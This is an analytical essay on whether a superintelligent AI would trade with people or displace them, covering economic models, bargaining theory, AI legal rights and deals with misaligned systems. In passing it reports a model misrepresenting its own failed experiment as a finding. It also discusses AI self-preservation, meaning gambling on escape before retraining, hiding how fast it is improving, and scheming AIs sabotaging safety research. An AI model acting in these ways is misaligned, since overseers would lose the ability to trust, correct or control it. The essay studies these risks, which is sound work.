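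Luck limits how far ahead anyone can plan, and more intelligence extends that limit only slightly. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Wars and markets are probably at least as hard to predict as the weather.

These are good reasons to doubt stories in which a machine invents its way to world domination over a weekend, but they are less reassuring about slower routes. Working ten times faster than an opponent is an enormous advantage. Making money, breaking into computers and persuading people may need no new physics, just as Cortés defeated the Aztecs with weapons he already had.

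### The gap in late 2026

Machines have already solved some problems that the best people had failed to solve for generations. Anthropic's Fable resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 question about when one can reverse a certain kind of algebraic formula. AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face* is about a question that Fable got wrong and a rival model got right, but it also mentions this result and ten more major problems that a then-unreleased OpenAI model solved.

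The results are very different for ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published by Epoch AI on 17 November 2026, reports that six models were tested on tasks that Epoch's own staff do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ran a pilot experiment in which it set too low a limit on how much text the systems under test could write, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the systems. Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, included too much information.

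A 65% score still means a failed task, because someone has to find and fix the mistakes. But the test is a little harder on machines than it looks, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably at the first attempt, leaving only tasks that still needed people.

METR tries to measure AI progress on a single scale, the time horizon. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as that time increases. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. This length measures the task's difficulty, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 16 hours.

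The length of task an agent can handle depends heavily on how reliable it has to be. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours, the curve through those two points gives its chance of success on a task of t hours as 16/(16 + t). It would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. This matters for any long plan in which one mistake would make the plan fail.

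When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The model's horizon at 80% reliability was 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The chart had shown horizons doubling every four months. On 20 November METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check, but METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

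Even within software, the time a task takes people is an awkward measure of how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

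Naam argues that the benchmark also overstates what the machines can do. On real work inside AI companies, he puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Part of the difference comes from METR's method, since its human testers are new to each task and an expert in the area could be much faster. But agents are quickly getting better at real work too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that their success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

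### An uneven profile

The ant comparison puts every creature on a single scale, with ants near the bottom and the machine at the top. Current systems don't fit at one point on that scale because their abilities are uneven. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes Fable 5.2 as almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but well behind people in parts of many tasks. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent and very unwise, able to solve extremely hard problems but with great trouble working out what the user wanted.

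Machines' abilities are even more uneven in physical work. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports a test in which nine language models controlled a simulated robot. The best one, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and could play a toy piano. None of the models got any laundry into the washing machine, and they put away a total of five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher.

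When a machine's abilities are this uneven, its average matters less than which abilities a conflict would require. Its worst skills would hold it back if it had to run mines, power stations and chip factories by itself. But it might need only its best skill to break into the computers that control them, so it could be dangerous long before it was a full superintelligence. The weak spots may also be temporary. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on another robot benchmark, up from 27.6% for the previous version. Until those weaknesses are gone, a machine will often need people to move, repair or build things for it.

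## Whether a machine would gain by trading with people

A machine that needed people to repair its power stations would have a reason to pay them, or at least to keep them alive. This is a problem for premise 4, that people have nothing the machine would rather trade for than take. The usual reply is that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) agrees that they don't, but for a different reason than most people assume.

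### What ants could do for people

The retort assumes people are so much bigger and cleverer than ants that they could do anything an ant does and take anything an ant has. Katja Grace objects that this treats trade as a swap of existing goods. Ants own almost nothing, but they could do a lot of work, most of which nobody can get by force. Killing a colony yields only its dirt and a little food. Willing ants could clear buildup from pipes, clean the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue to cracks no hand can reach, and check inside walls for smoke. Farmers have used ants against crop pests since about 400 AD.

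Grace also estimates whether ants would be worth their wages. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants eat 2 kilograms, which costs about $3 if they accept sugar. She raises the wage to $5 because the ants might want more than subsistence to give up foraging. In return, they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria. If a colony of meat ants takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot (a small marsupial), it moves about 70 grams a day, and the crumbs on the floor probably weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll. Human cleaners in the United States cost around $35 an hour, so $5 would buy less than nine minutes of their time. This rough estimate probably undervalues the ants, because the colony that stripped the bandicoot was probably much smaller than a million. A colony that ate 2 kilograms a day would hardly need three weeks to finish 1.5 kilograms of meat.

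Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. People can't tell ants what they want done or offer them anything in return, and an ant may not remember a promise it made five minutes ago. Even a simple message would help both sides. If the ants in a kitchen understood that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving at once, they would avoid being poisoned and the owner would get the kitchen back.

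AI systems can already talk to people, so this obstacle won't exist between people and a superintelligence. Grace argues that trade needs very few shared ideas, so it could work even if the superintelligence's thoughts were far beyond human ones. She points out that "go over there and we won't kill you" would be useful even to ants. But that offer is only useful if there is somewhere to go. A machine that wanted one valley could avoid a fight by asking the residents to leave, but if it wanted all the sunlight, it would have nowhere to send them.

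Grace concedes that machines may eventually be able to do everything people can, whereas ants can do things that people can't. People would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people. She wonders whether AI will want to trade with ants for longer than with people, since it could probably work out how to talk to ants. But she sees no reason why machines should become able to do everything people can at the same moment they become very powerful, and she expects people to keep some niche uses for a while.

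Communication may also matter less than she suggests. People communicate with dogs well enough to train them but seldom bargain with them. A sheepdog gets food and shelter, while its owner decides where it lives and whether it has puppies. Slave owners could talk with the people they enslaved. So a shared language makes trade possible, but the stronger side may still prefer ownership.

Another reply is that ants are limited mainly by their minds. A colony that understood English still could not follow a plan or take on an unfamiliar job, and people might understand a superintelligence's projects no better. This seems right about the most difficult work, but less so about moving a crate or replacing a pump, which a person can do without knowing what the project is for.

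### Comparative advantage

Many people think Grace concedes too much, because trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at making everything. The economist David Ricardo showed this in 1817 with his principle of comparative advantage. The gains depend on how much of other goods each side must give up to make something. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* (2026) applies the idea to AI, arguing that computing power is scarce, so machines will have to specialise and leave people the work that depends on judgment, physical presence and improvisation.

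Suppose a machine and a person can each spend an hour making either mathematical proofs or chairs.

| | Proofs per hour | Chairs per hour | Cost of one chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 100 | 1 proof |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 1/10 of a proof |

Suppose a person can write 1 proof or make 10 chairs in an hour, and a machine can produce 100 of either. The machine is a hundred times better at proofs and ten times better at chairs, but it gives up a whole proof for each chair it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of one. If they trade at half a proof per chair, the person can spend the hour making 10 chairs and trade them for 5 proofs, instead of writing 1 proof alone. The machine gets 10 chairs for 5 proofs, whereas making them itself would have meant giving up 10. Any rate between a tenth of a proof and one proof per chair would leave both better off.

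But the person also needs food, warmth and somewhere to live. If the machine could use the land and energy that support the person for that hour to make 20 proofs, it would gain 20 by removing the person and only 5 by trading. Bargaining the person down to the least they would accept would raise the gain from trading to only 9. Even if the person worked for nothing, the machine would do better with the land, since the chairs are worth only 10 proofs to it.

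Ricardo's result is arithmetically correct, but it compares trading with being left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that this assumes each side owns itself and can refuse the deal. If the ruler of England conquered Portugal, he would still have a reason to divide the work efficiently between the two countries, but whether the Portuguese gained would depend on how he felt about them. Likewise, if the land were worth only 3 proofs, the machine would have a reason to keep the person alive, but it might take the chairs without giving anything in return if guarding a prisoner meant giving up fewer than 5 proofs.

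Trade also has to be easy to arrange. A commenter on the same essay imagines a toddler offering to make dinner from $77 worth of ingredients, and asks at what price anyone should accept. The toddler may well have a comparative advantage at something, but the adult has to watch the stove, check the food and perhaps cook it again. In the chair example, the machine makes 5 proofs in three minutes. If explaining the order and inspecting the chairs takes it longer than that, trading at half a proof per chair isn't worthwhile.

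The example also gives the machine a fixed number of hours, so each hour it spends on chairs is one it can't spend on proofs. A machine that can build copies of itself has no such limit. Land and energy that yield 20 proofs an hour can run a fifth of another machine, which can make 20 chairs an hour, while the person makes 10. So once the machine can turn land and energy into more workers, the person is a worse use of that land and energy, even for making chairs.

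Yudkowsky applies this point to the idea that people could buy sunlight from a superintelligence. In his Arnault comparison, that would be like selling the billionaire an Oreo for $77 when he can buy one for less elsewhere.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has written about the economics of AI, replied in the comments that this leaves out the harm a machine could do to itself by taking things by force. People resist being killed, laws and norms protect them, and other AIs might distrust a machine that attacked others. He notes that the United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but has no good reason to, because the gains wouldn't make up for even small losses. Others answered that a sufficiently advanced machine could kill everyone with almost no loss to itself.

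Removing people would set the machine back once, while the gain from their land would continue. In the example, removal yields 15 proofs an hour more than trade, so even if it used resources that could have produced a million proofs, the machine would make up the loss in less than eight years. If the land were worth only 3 proofs an hour, removal would never leave the machine better off. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest where human land and energy are of little use to the machine, or where the machine cares much more about the near future than later years.

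### Horses

Yudkowsky's best-known example is the horse. He writes that Ricardo's law doesn't imply that "Horses won't get sent to glue factories after cars roll out." Several earlier predictions of the horse's demise had proved wrong. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a horse could pull about 50 times as much weight along a canal as on a road, but cheaper transport meant more goods to move, and overall demand for horses held up. Railways then destroyed the long-distance coach trade. The number of coaches running between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

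Engines that could replace horses at nearly everything ended this. In a 1915 booklet, a tractor company promised that farmers would always keep some horses for "the light jobs". That seemed right for a long time, since even in 1940 most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. But by 1960 the country's horse population had fallen 85% from its peak. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in some kinds of farm work, but that only helps a horse whose work is worth more than its upkeep. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but the essay suggests that the other costs of keeping a horse, such as stables, vets and the farmer's time, didn't fall with it.

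Few of those horses went to glue factories at first. In 1940, federally inspected slaughterhouses took only about 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from American farms, partly because farmers were fond of their animals. Most of the others presumably grew old and were not replaced. The number of horses has since risen from 4.5 million in 1959 to about 6.65 million, according to a commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*. Most of the jobs that remain, such as racing and pony rides, require an actual horse. These jobs exist because people like horses, so they don't show what a machine indifferent to people would do.

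The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok doesn't expect AI to replace human workers as engines replaced horses. His *What About The Horses?* (2025) answers the many readers who raised this comparison against his earlier essay, *AGI will not make labor worthless*. He thinks engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses, but AI will be an imperfect substitute for people. He also argues that people, unlike horses, can use new technology to become more productive, and that they own the AIs and will spend some of the profits on things other people make.

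Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any work a person can, so the claim about imperfect substitutes partly relies on AI falling short of this. Ownership is a better reason for hope, because people can own the machines that replace their labor, as horses could not. But ownership would not help against the machine in the ant comparison, which has escaped its owners' control.

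### Furs and land

Yudkowsky also says that trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land wasn't always the most profitable choice for Europeans, because the land could be worth more than the labour of the people on it. The obvious reply is that Europeans traded with them extensively for centuries. The economic historians Carlos and Lewis trace the fur trade back to European fishermen who fished for cod off Newfoundland and exchanged knives, other iron goods and textiles for pelts. When beaver hats became fashionable in the late sixteenth century, firms appeared that dealt only in furs. For a time, Massachusetts accepted wampum, beads that Native Americans made from shells, as legal money.

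Settlers and governments often paid for land as well. By the twentieth century they had spent some $800 million on it, according to the Independent Institute. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994), as summarised by The American Conservative, argues that settlers and governments bought land or fought for it depending on which cost less. Better weapons made fighting cheaper, and clear land rights that other tribes recognised made bargaining cheaper.

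In each decade from 1790 to 1840, the United States signed far more treaties with Native Americans than it fought battles with them, but over the next three decades battles outnumbered treaties. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* links the change to the standing army established during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia.

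The army can't be the whole explanation. *Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier* (Allen, Anderson and Diao, 2026) compiles records of violence involving more than 200 tribes in 21 western states. It finds that small groups of settlers started most of the conflicts, in counties where government hardly existed, and that the killing stopped when government institutions arrived. But the end of the killing didn't guarantee tribes a fair price for their land. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) concludes that the government used its military strength to pay less in treaties, and that later in the century it took land by force.

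The reply is right that a large difference in power didn't prevent trade, but trade didn't protect the land either, as Yudkowsky says. Much depended on what the stronger side wanted. A fur trader needed skilled trappers and a lot of forest, so he had a reason to leave people where they were, while a farmer who wanted to plough the same ground had a reason to remove them. A superintelligence would be more like the trader if it wanted human labour, and more like the farmer if it wanted space for solar panels.

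### Wages after full automation

Economists have studied a gentler version of the problem, in which machines can do people's jobs but everyone still respects property and contracts. While machines can do only some of the work, automation can raise people's pay, just as canals made horses' work more valuable. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that further automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, while reducing workers' share of national income. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, pay for cognitive work in 2030 is 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, but pay for other work grows faster than it otherwise would.

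In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do every job, including physical work through the machines they control, and computing power grows without limit. People may keep working, but nobody will pay them more than it would cost to replace them with computing power. In the chair example, an hour of the person's work saves the machine six minutes, so the person can earn at most the value of six minutes of machine time for that hour.

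The share of income that goes to workers can then be no larger than

H / (Q + H)

where Q is all the computing power in the economy and H is the computing power needed to replace every worker. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the higher figure, replacing 8 billion people would take about 8 × 10²⁷. Workers could receive up to half of all income when the machines reached that total, and about 1% when they reached a hundred times as much. The world's computers now manage about 10²¹, so that point is a long way off, but Restrepo also cites an estimate that they could eventually reach 10⁵⁴.

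A tiny share of an enormous economy can still be a good income. Restrepo shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they didn't, some could move to a zone without AGI, produce things in the old way and earn their old wages. This again depends on people having the option of being left alone, and Restrepo says the argument fails if the zone has to compete with machines for other scarce resources, such as land or energy. He thinks AGI would help expand the supply of both. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading his paper as a formal version of the argument that a superintelligence would trade with people as people might trade with ants.

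Barnett is more worried about land. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, which he wrote in January 2025, uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

L is the number of workers, human or machine, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. If labor and capital both grow by a factor of m while land stays fixed, wages are multiplied by m⁻ᶜ. If c is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in labor and capital would halve wages.

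Technology would only have to double productivity to make up for that, and Barnett thinks wages could well rise for many years after AGI arrives. But technology can't improve forever. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding machine workers pushes wages down. When all workers were human, wages below subsistence eventually rose again because starvation left fewer workers. With machine workers, wages can stay below human subsistence, because machines can keep working for the price of their energy. Barnett guesses there is about a 1 in 3 chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to live on, and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100.

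The chair maker would have the same problem even in a peaceful market. An hour's work can't earn more than 10 proofs, but the machine would pay 20 for the land and energy that keep the worker alive, so a worker who had to rent them couldn't afford to. Someone who owned twice as much as they needed could rent half to the machine and live without working.

A collapse in wages therefore need not mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off, because they will have income from investments and other sources. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the answer, but the arithmetic holds as long as most people own something or receive a share from those who do. Their prediction also requires machines to respect human ownership once they no longer need human work.

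Grace's essay therefore refutes the part of the ant comparison that treats a large capability gap as proof of uselessness. Ants are useless to people mainly because nobody can hire them, whereas a machine that still needed human hands could easily hire people. But premise 4 can hold even if people are useful, because a machine may want their land more than their work. Their usefulness would then protect them only if the machine would lose more by taking the land than it would gain.

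## How bargaining power changes as machines grow stronger

If a machine would lose by fighting people for what they have, it has a reason to bargain with them. How good a bargain people could get depends largely on what each side would have if talks failed, which economists call the disagreement point.

### What each side has without a deal

Suppose people and a machine have 100 units of resources to divide. Under one simple rule, each side gets what it would have without a deal (its disagreement payoff) plus half of what the deal adds (the surplus).

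| Machine without a deal | People without a deal | Surplus | Machine with a deal | People with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 95 | 5 |
| 98 | 0 | 2 | 99 | 1 |

When a fight would ruin both sides equally, people and the machine split everything evenly. When the machine could take 98 of 100 units by force and the fight would destroy the other 2, people get 1, and only because the machine would rather give up 1 unit than lose 2. Under this rule, people who are certain to lose everything in a fight can expect half of what the machine would lose by fighting them, including any useful work they would have done for it.

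The payoffs also depend on each side's chance of winning a war. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) give an example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side is equally likely to win. Each side can then expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, while an equal split would give each 50%. If the machine's chance of winning rose to 90%, it could expect 72% from fighting and people could expect 8%. A deal that shared equally the 20% saved by avoiding war would then give the machine 82% and people 18%.

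A machine wouldn't have to split the gains equally. If the two sides divided the surplus in proportion to their disagreement payoffs, people with a payoff of 0 would get nothing. But even 1% of the gains could be plenty for people if the machine controlled the solar system, because so little of the Sun's output reaches Earth. The greater worry is that the machine might later find a way to fight that uses fewer resources, and stop sharing.

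Ants on a building site have no disagreement payoff and, because nobody can negotiate with them, no seat at the table.

### What people hold now

People are in a far stronger position than the ants, because today's AI systems depend on them for almost everything.

| Source of leverage | Why it works now | How it could erode |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | Human crews keep power stations and grids running | Robots take over the maintenance |
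| Chips | People own the computers and make the replacements | Machines control enough working chips to last for years |
| Factories and mines | Much of the work still needs human hands | Cheaper and more skilful robots replace the workers |
| Legal authority | Owners may change or delete an AI, and courts and police will back them | Officials rely on AI advice, or a machine wins money and human allies |
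| The off switch | Operators can shut down a model that misbehaves | Copies spread to other computers, or hospitals and banks can't work without the model |

Much of this could happen without any rebellion, because a company that automates a power station is probably just trying to save money. An off switch can also become less useful while still working, because people might not dare to shut down an AI system if that would also shut down hospitals and payments. This growing dependence lowers the human disagreement payoff, while the machine's rises as it becomes more self-sufficient.

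Humans may not lose all these sources of leverage at once. But a machine that still needed human labor might get it by persuading or paying people, much as Cortés found allies against the Aztecs.

Salib and Goldstein suggest deliberately preserving some leverage. Even an unreliable off switch would make an attack riskier for the machine. They also mention a "dead hand" system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which might harm machines much more than people. If it raised the losses from conquest from 2 units to 20, the equal split would give people 10 units instead of 1. But a machine would then have a strong reason to disable the system before attacking, and an accidental trigger could be very damaging.

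### Why a stronger side's promises may be worthless

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight. War destroys things, so both sides should prefer some peaceful division to fighting. One of his answers is that states know things about their own strength that their rivals don't, and have reasons to bluff. Another is the commitment problem, in which a side that will be stronger later can't credibly promise to honour today's terms.

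A simplified version of his model shows how this can make an early fight rational. Suppose people and a machine have 100 units to divide every year for ten years. If they fought this year, people would have an 80% chance of winning and the winner would take all 1,000 units, but people would lose 200 units by fighting. On average, fighting now would leave them with 0.8 × 1,000 − 200 = 600 units. From next year the machine would be so strong that people would get only 5 units a year. Even if it gave them all 100 this year, waiting would leave them with 100 + 9 × 5 = 145.

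Yet both sides would prefer a steady deal that gave people 65 units a year. People would get 650 in total and the machine 350, whereas the machine could expect at most 200 from a fight. But nothing would make the machine keep giving people 65 units next year, and everyone knows this in advance.

Neither side in this example has to be malicious or mistaken about the other. Fearon writes that the declining side attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later. He thinks this kind of fear made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, when Russia's army was growing, although he doubts it caused the war by itself.

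Concessions can create the same problem if they make the other side stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. The two countries then fought the Winter War, which both had wanted to avoid. Powell (2006) showed that preventive wars and disputes over sources of future power have the same basic mechanism.

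If machines are the rising side, people have a reason to shut down or retrain a machine even while it is offering them fair terms. They also have a much easier option than Germany, which couldn't simply decide that Russia would stop growing. People build the machines, so they can decline to build stronger ones. Declining is harder for a company or country whose rivals keep building them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to those rivals and concludes that there is a significant risk that states will fight before one of them develops superintelligence.

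An individual AI system may instead lose bargaining power over time, because its developers can retrain it or replace it with a more capable model that has different goals. Even if they promise to respect its interests, they may have no reason to keep the promise once they no longer need its help. Such a system might therefore gamble on a small chance of escape or takeover while it still has one.

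A machine that expects to grow stronger has more reason to wait. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that the standard models predict that states will keep the peace while their power is rising, but that Germany and Japan went to war while rising. A patient machine might also hide how quickly it was improving so that people wouldn't act early. Or it could accept limits on its own growth to reassure them. Fearon points out that European powers sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for a similar reason. Limits on a machine's computing power could work the same way, but only if people could check that it obeyed them.

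### Property and contracts for AI

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think the law could make peace more attractive to both sides. They would let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them, as corporations can. Their argument is about human safety and doesn't depend on whether AI systems can suffer.

The argument begins with a game in which people and an AI system with different goals can each attack the other or leave it alone. People could attack by shutting the system down or retraining it.

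| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of 0 against an attacker. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have preferred peace, which would have given them 3,000 each. Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

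A right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. The AI would need to receive more than 1,000 to prefer working for people over attacking them. People would need to keep more than 3,000, or they would do better by leaving the AI alone, which would tempt it to attack. The two sides can meet both conditions if they have 5,000 to share, but not if they have 3,999.

The two sides also could not rely on a contract not to fight, because a successful attack would leave the victim with no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose ordinary contracts that a court could enforce, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each would have 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

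Trade doesn't remove the danger completely. If one side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help here too, by showing the AI that people intend to cooperate.

The figure of 1,667 depends on Salib and Goldstein's assumption that neither side cares less about later gains. They say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more trades. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, so it never reaches 5,000. Very short rounds would reduce this problem, since the two sides could trade many times before later gains lost much of their value.

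The model also stops when one side attacks, but a victorious machine could keep working. If it could earn 2 units per round alone, trade would need more than 5,000 rounds to overtake conquest, and if it could earn 3, trade never would. Salib and Goldstein accept that their plan fails if the machine has nothing to gain from human labour, or if it needs the energy that keeps people alive.

Fearon's example of two gunslingers shows why repeated dealings may not be enough to keep the peace. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, although both prefer peace to an open gunfight. Neither can deter the other by threatening to retaliate later, because the victim would be dead.

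Rights could also make the machine more dangerous. It could use its earnings to buy computing power, influence or weapons until it no longer needed peace, much as the Finns feared Stalin would use their islands. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst rights delay the conflict. But people might have a chance of winning only the earlier conflict. The reply also relies on their assumption that attacking is the best choice for an AI without rights, and they acknowledge that the situation could be modeled differently.

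To reduce this danger, they would attach duties to the rights. An AI might have to disclose how it used its computing power, and the law could bar it from buying weapons or improving itself without human oversight. They would also deny it a general right to privacy or to make copies of itself. These rules could slow its growth in power, but people would need enough leverage to enforce them.

Some experts worry that giving AI systems rights would make it illegal to shut them down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that courts already balance conflicting human rights, and could balance the rights of people and AI systems in the same way. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that people may be able to take a system offline temporarily without doing it permanent harm. A court could then hear the case after an emergency shutdown.

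*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving an AI stronger rights, including inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computing resources it needs to exist. Once those rights were secure, the AI might abandon the agreement. The need for legal protection from other AIs might give it a reason to keep the agreement, but AI systems could agree to protect one another without protecting people, who would by then have given up much of their control over the computers.

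### Deals while people are stronger

Developers try to give AI systems the right goals, and monitor them in case that fails. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a third line of defence, which is to pay a misaligned system to cooperate or turn itself in.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, published in June 2025, develops this idea for "schemers", systems that secretly pursue their own goals. It focuses on early schemers that have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future and expect more capable models to replace them. The developer would promise money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the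 AI had kept the deal.

Such an AI might accept very little. If it values resources in direct proportion to their amount, a 1% chance of controlling everything is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 1%. If it thinks people have only an even chance of keeping their promise, they must offer 2%. But if its satisfaction rises with the square root of what it controls, a guaranteed 0.01% would be enough, or 0.04% with an even chance that people keep their promise. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* considers the case for offering deals extremely strong because AIs with such diminishing returns would accept so little.

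But an AI would have good reason to doubt the offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that an AI is very vulnerable because people control so much of what it sees. A developer could show it a fake contract, or learn its secrets in a negotiation the AI would later forget. Independent trustees, money set aside in advance, and a record of keeping smaller promises would help.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* identifies several other obstacles. A company can't commit its government or future generations to a deal, and people can't easily check an AI's promise never to attempt a takeover. If progress is very fast, AI systems may quickly go from being controllable without a deal to being too powerful to accept one. The essay therefore favours deals that both sides can complete quickly, such as a developer paying a retired model to identify past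 sabotage in its own records. To be eligible for a deal, an AI needs only to behave better when people offer one and to respond to whether they keep it.

Waiting for more information can also make a deal impossible. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some agreements benefit both sides only while the future is uncertain. Two rivals with equal chances of winning might both agree to leave the loser a tenth of everything, but the winner would have no selfish reason to sign afterwards. The winner might also break an earlier agreement unless somebody outside its control could enforce it.

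The ant comparison describes where people would be after losing their leverage. Until then, people decide how much of the power and chip supply to automate, whether to keep a working off switch, and how soon to build systems that could defeat them. They could also try to strengthen their bargaining position. Salib and Goldstein suggest that brain-computer interfaces might greatly improve human thinking, and that AI systems might even help pay for the interfaces if they made people's work more valuable.

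## The proposal to join human brains to AI

Sharper thinking would give people more to bargain with, but Musk hopes to make bargaining unnecessary. He wants brain-computer interfaces to lead to merging, which means joining human brains to AI so closely that the two work as one mind. People would then have no separate AI to bargain with, because it would be part of the people it might otherwise push aside.

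### Musk's argument

Musk made his fullest case in 2017 to Tim Urban, the blogger whose earlier essay had helped to spread the ant comparison. Urban quotes him at length in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. Musk began by claiming that AI will far surpass human intelligence. His example was AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five and about a year later was beating all the best players every time. Go allows far more moves than chess, and video games such as Dota 2 allow far more than Go. Musk expected AI to win at each in turn, and eventually in the real world, which has the most possibilities. At that point, he said, a small group might monopolise the power of AI, or the AI might escape control.

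Musk no longer thought anyone could prevent this. In 2015 he had told Urban that people shouldn't build superintelligence at all. Two years later he said his warnings had clearly had no effect, so he would have to help develop it in a good way. By then he and Sam Altman had started OpenAI, which at first planned to publish its discoveries so that no single inventor could get far ahead. Musk said it would be fine if everyone came from Superman's planet, but a problem if there were only one Superman and he had Hitler's personality.

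Musk divides the brain into two layers: the limbic system, which he associates with emotions and appetites, and the cortex, which reasons and plans. This is a simplification, since emotion and reasoning rely on overlapping parts of the brain. He says phones and computers already form a third layer. One person with a laptop can out-calculate an Empire State Building full of people with calculators, and people who leave their phones at home feel as though they have lost a limb. In his view, people are therefore already cyborgs, and an implant would only improve the connection. Torres (2026) makes the same observation in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, but warns that people are growing used to a push to digitise humanity itself.

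Musk thinks the weak point of the third layer is output, because people can send information to their devices only by speaking or moving their fingers. Phones made this worse because people type on them with two thumbs instead of ten fingers. In a speech in Dubai in February 2017, he compared a person's output of about 10 bits per second with a computer's trillion. At those rates, a person would need more than 3,000 years to send what a computer sends in one second. ITPro took the 10 bits for the speed at which people process information, but *Cyborg Future?*, a report on the same speech, makes clear that he meant typing.

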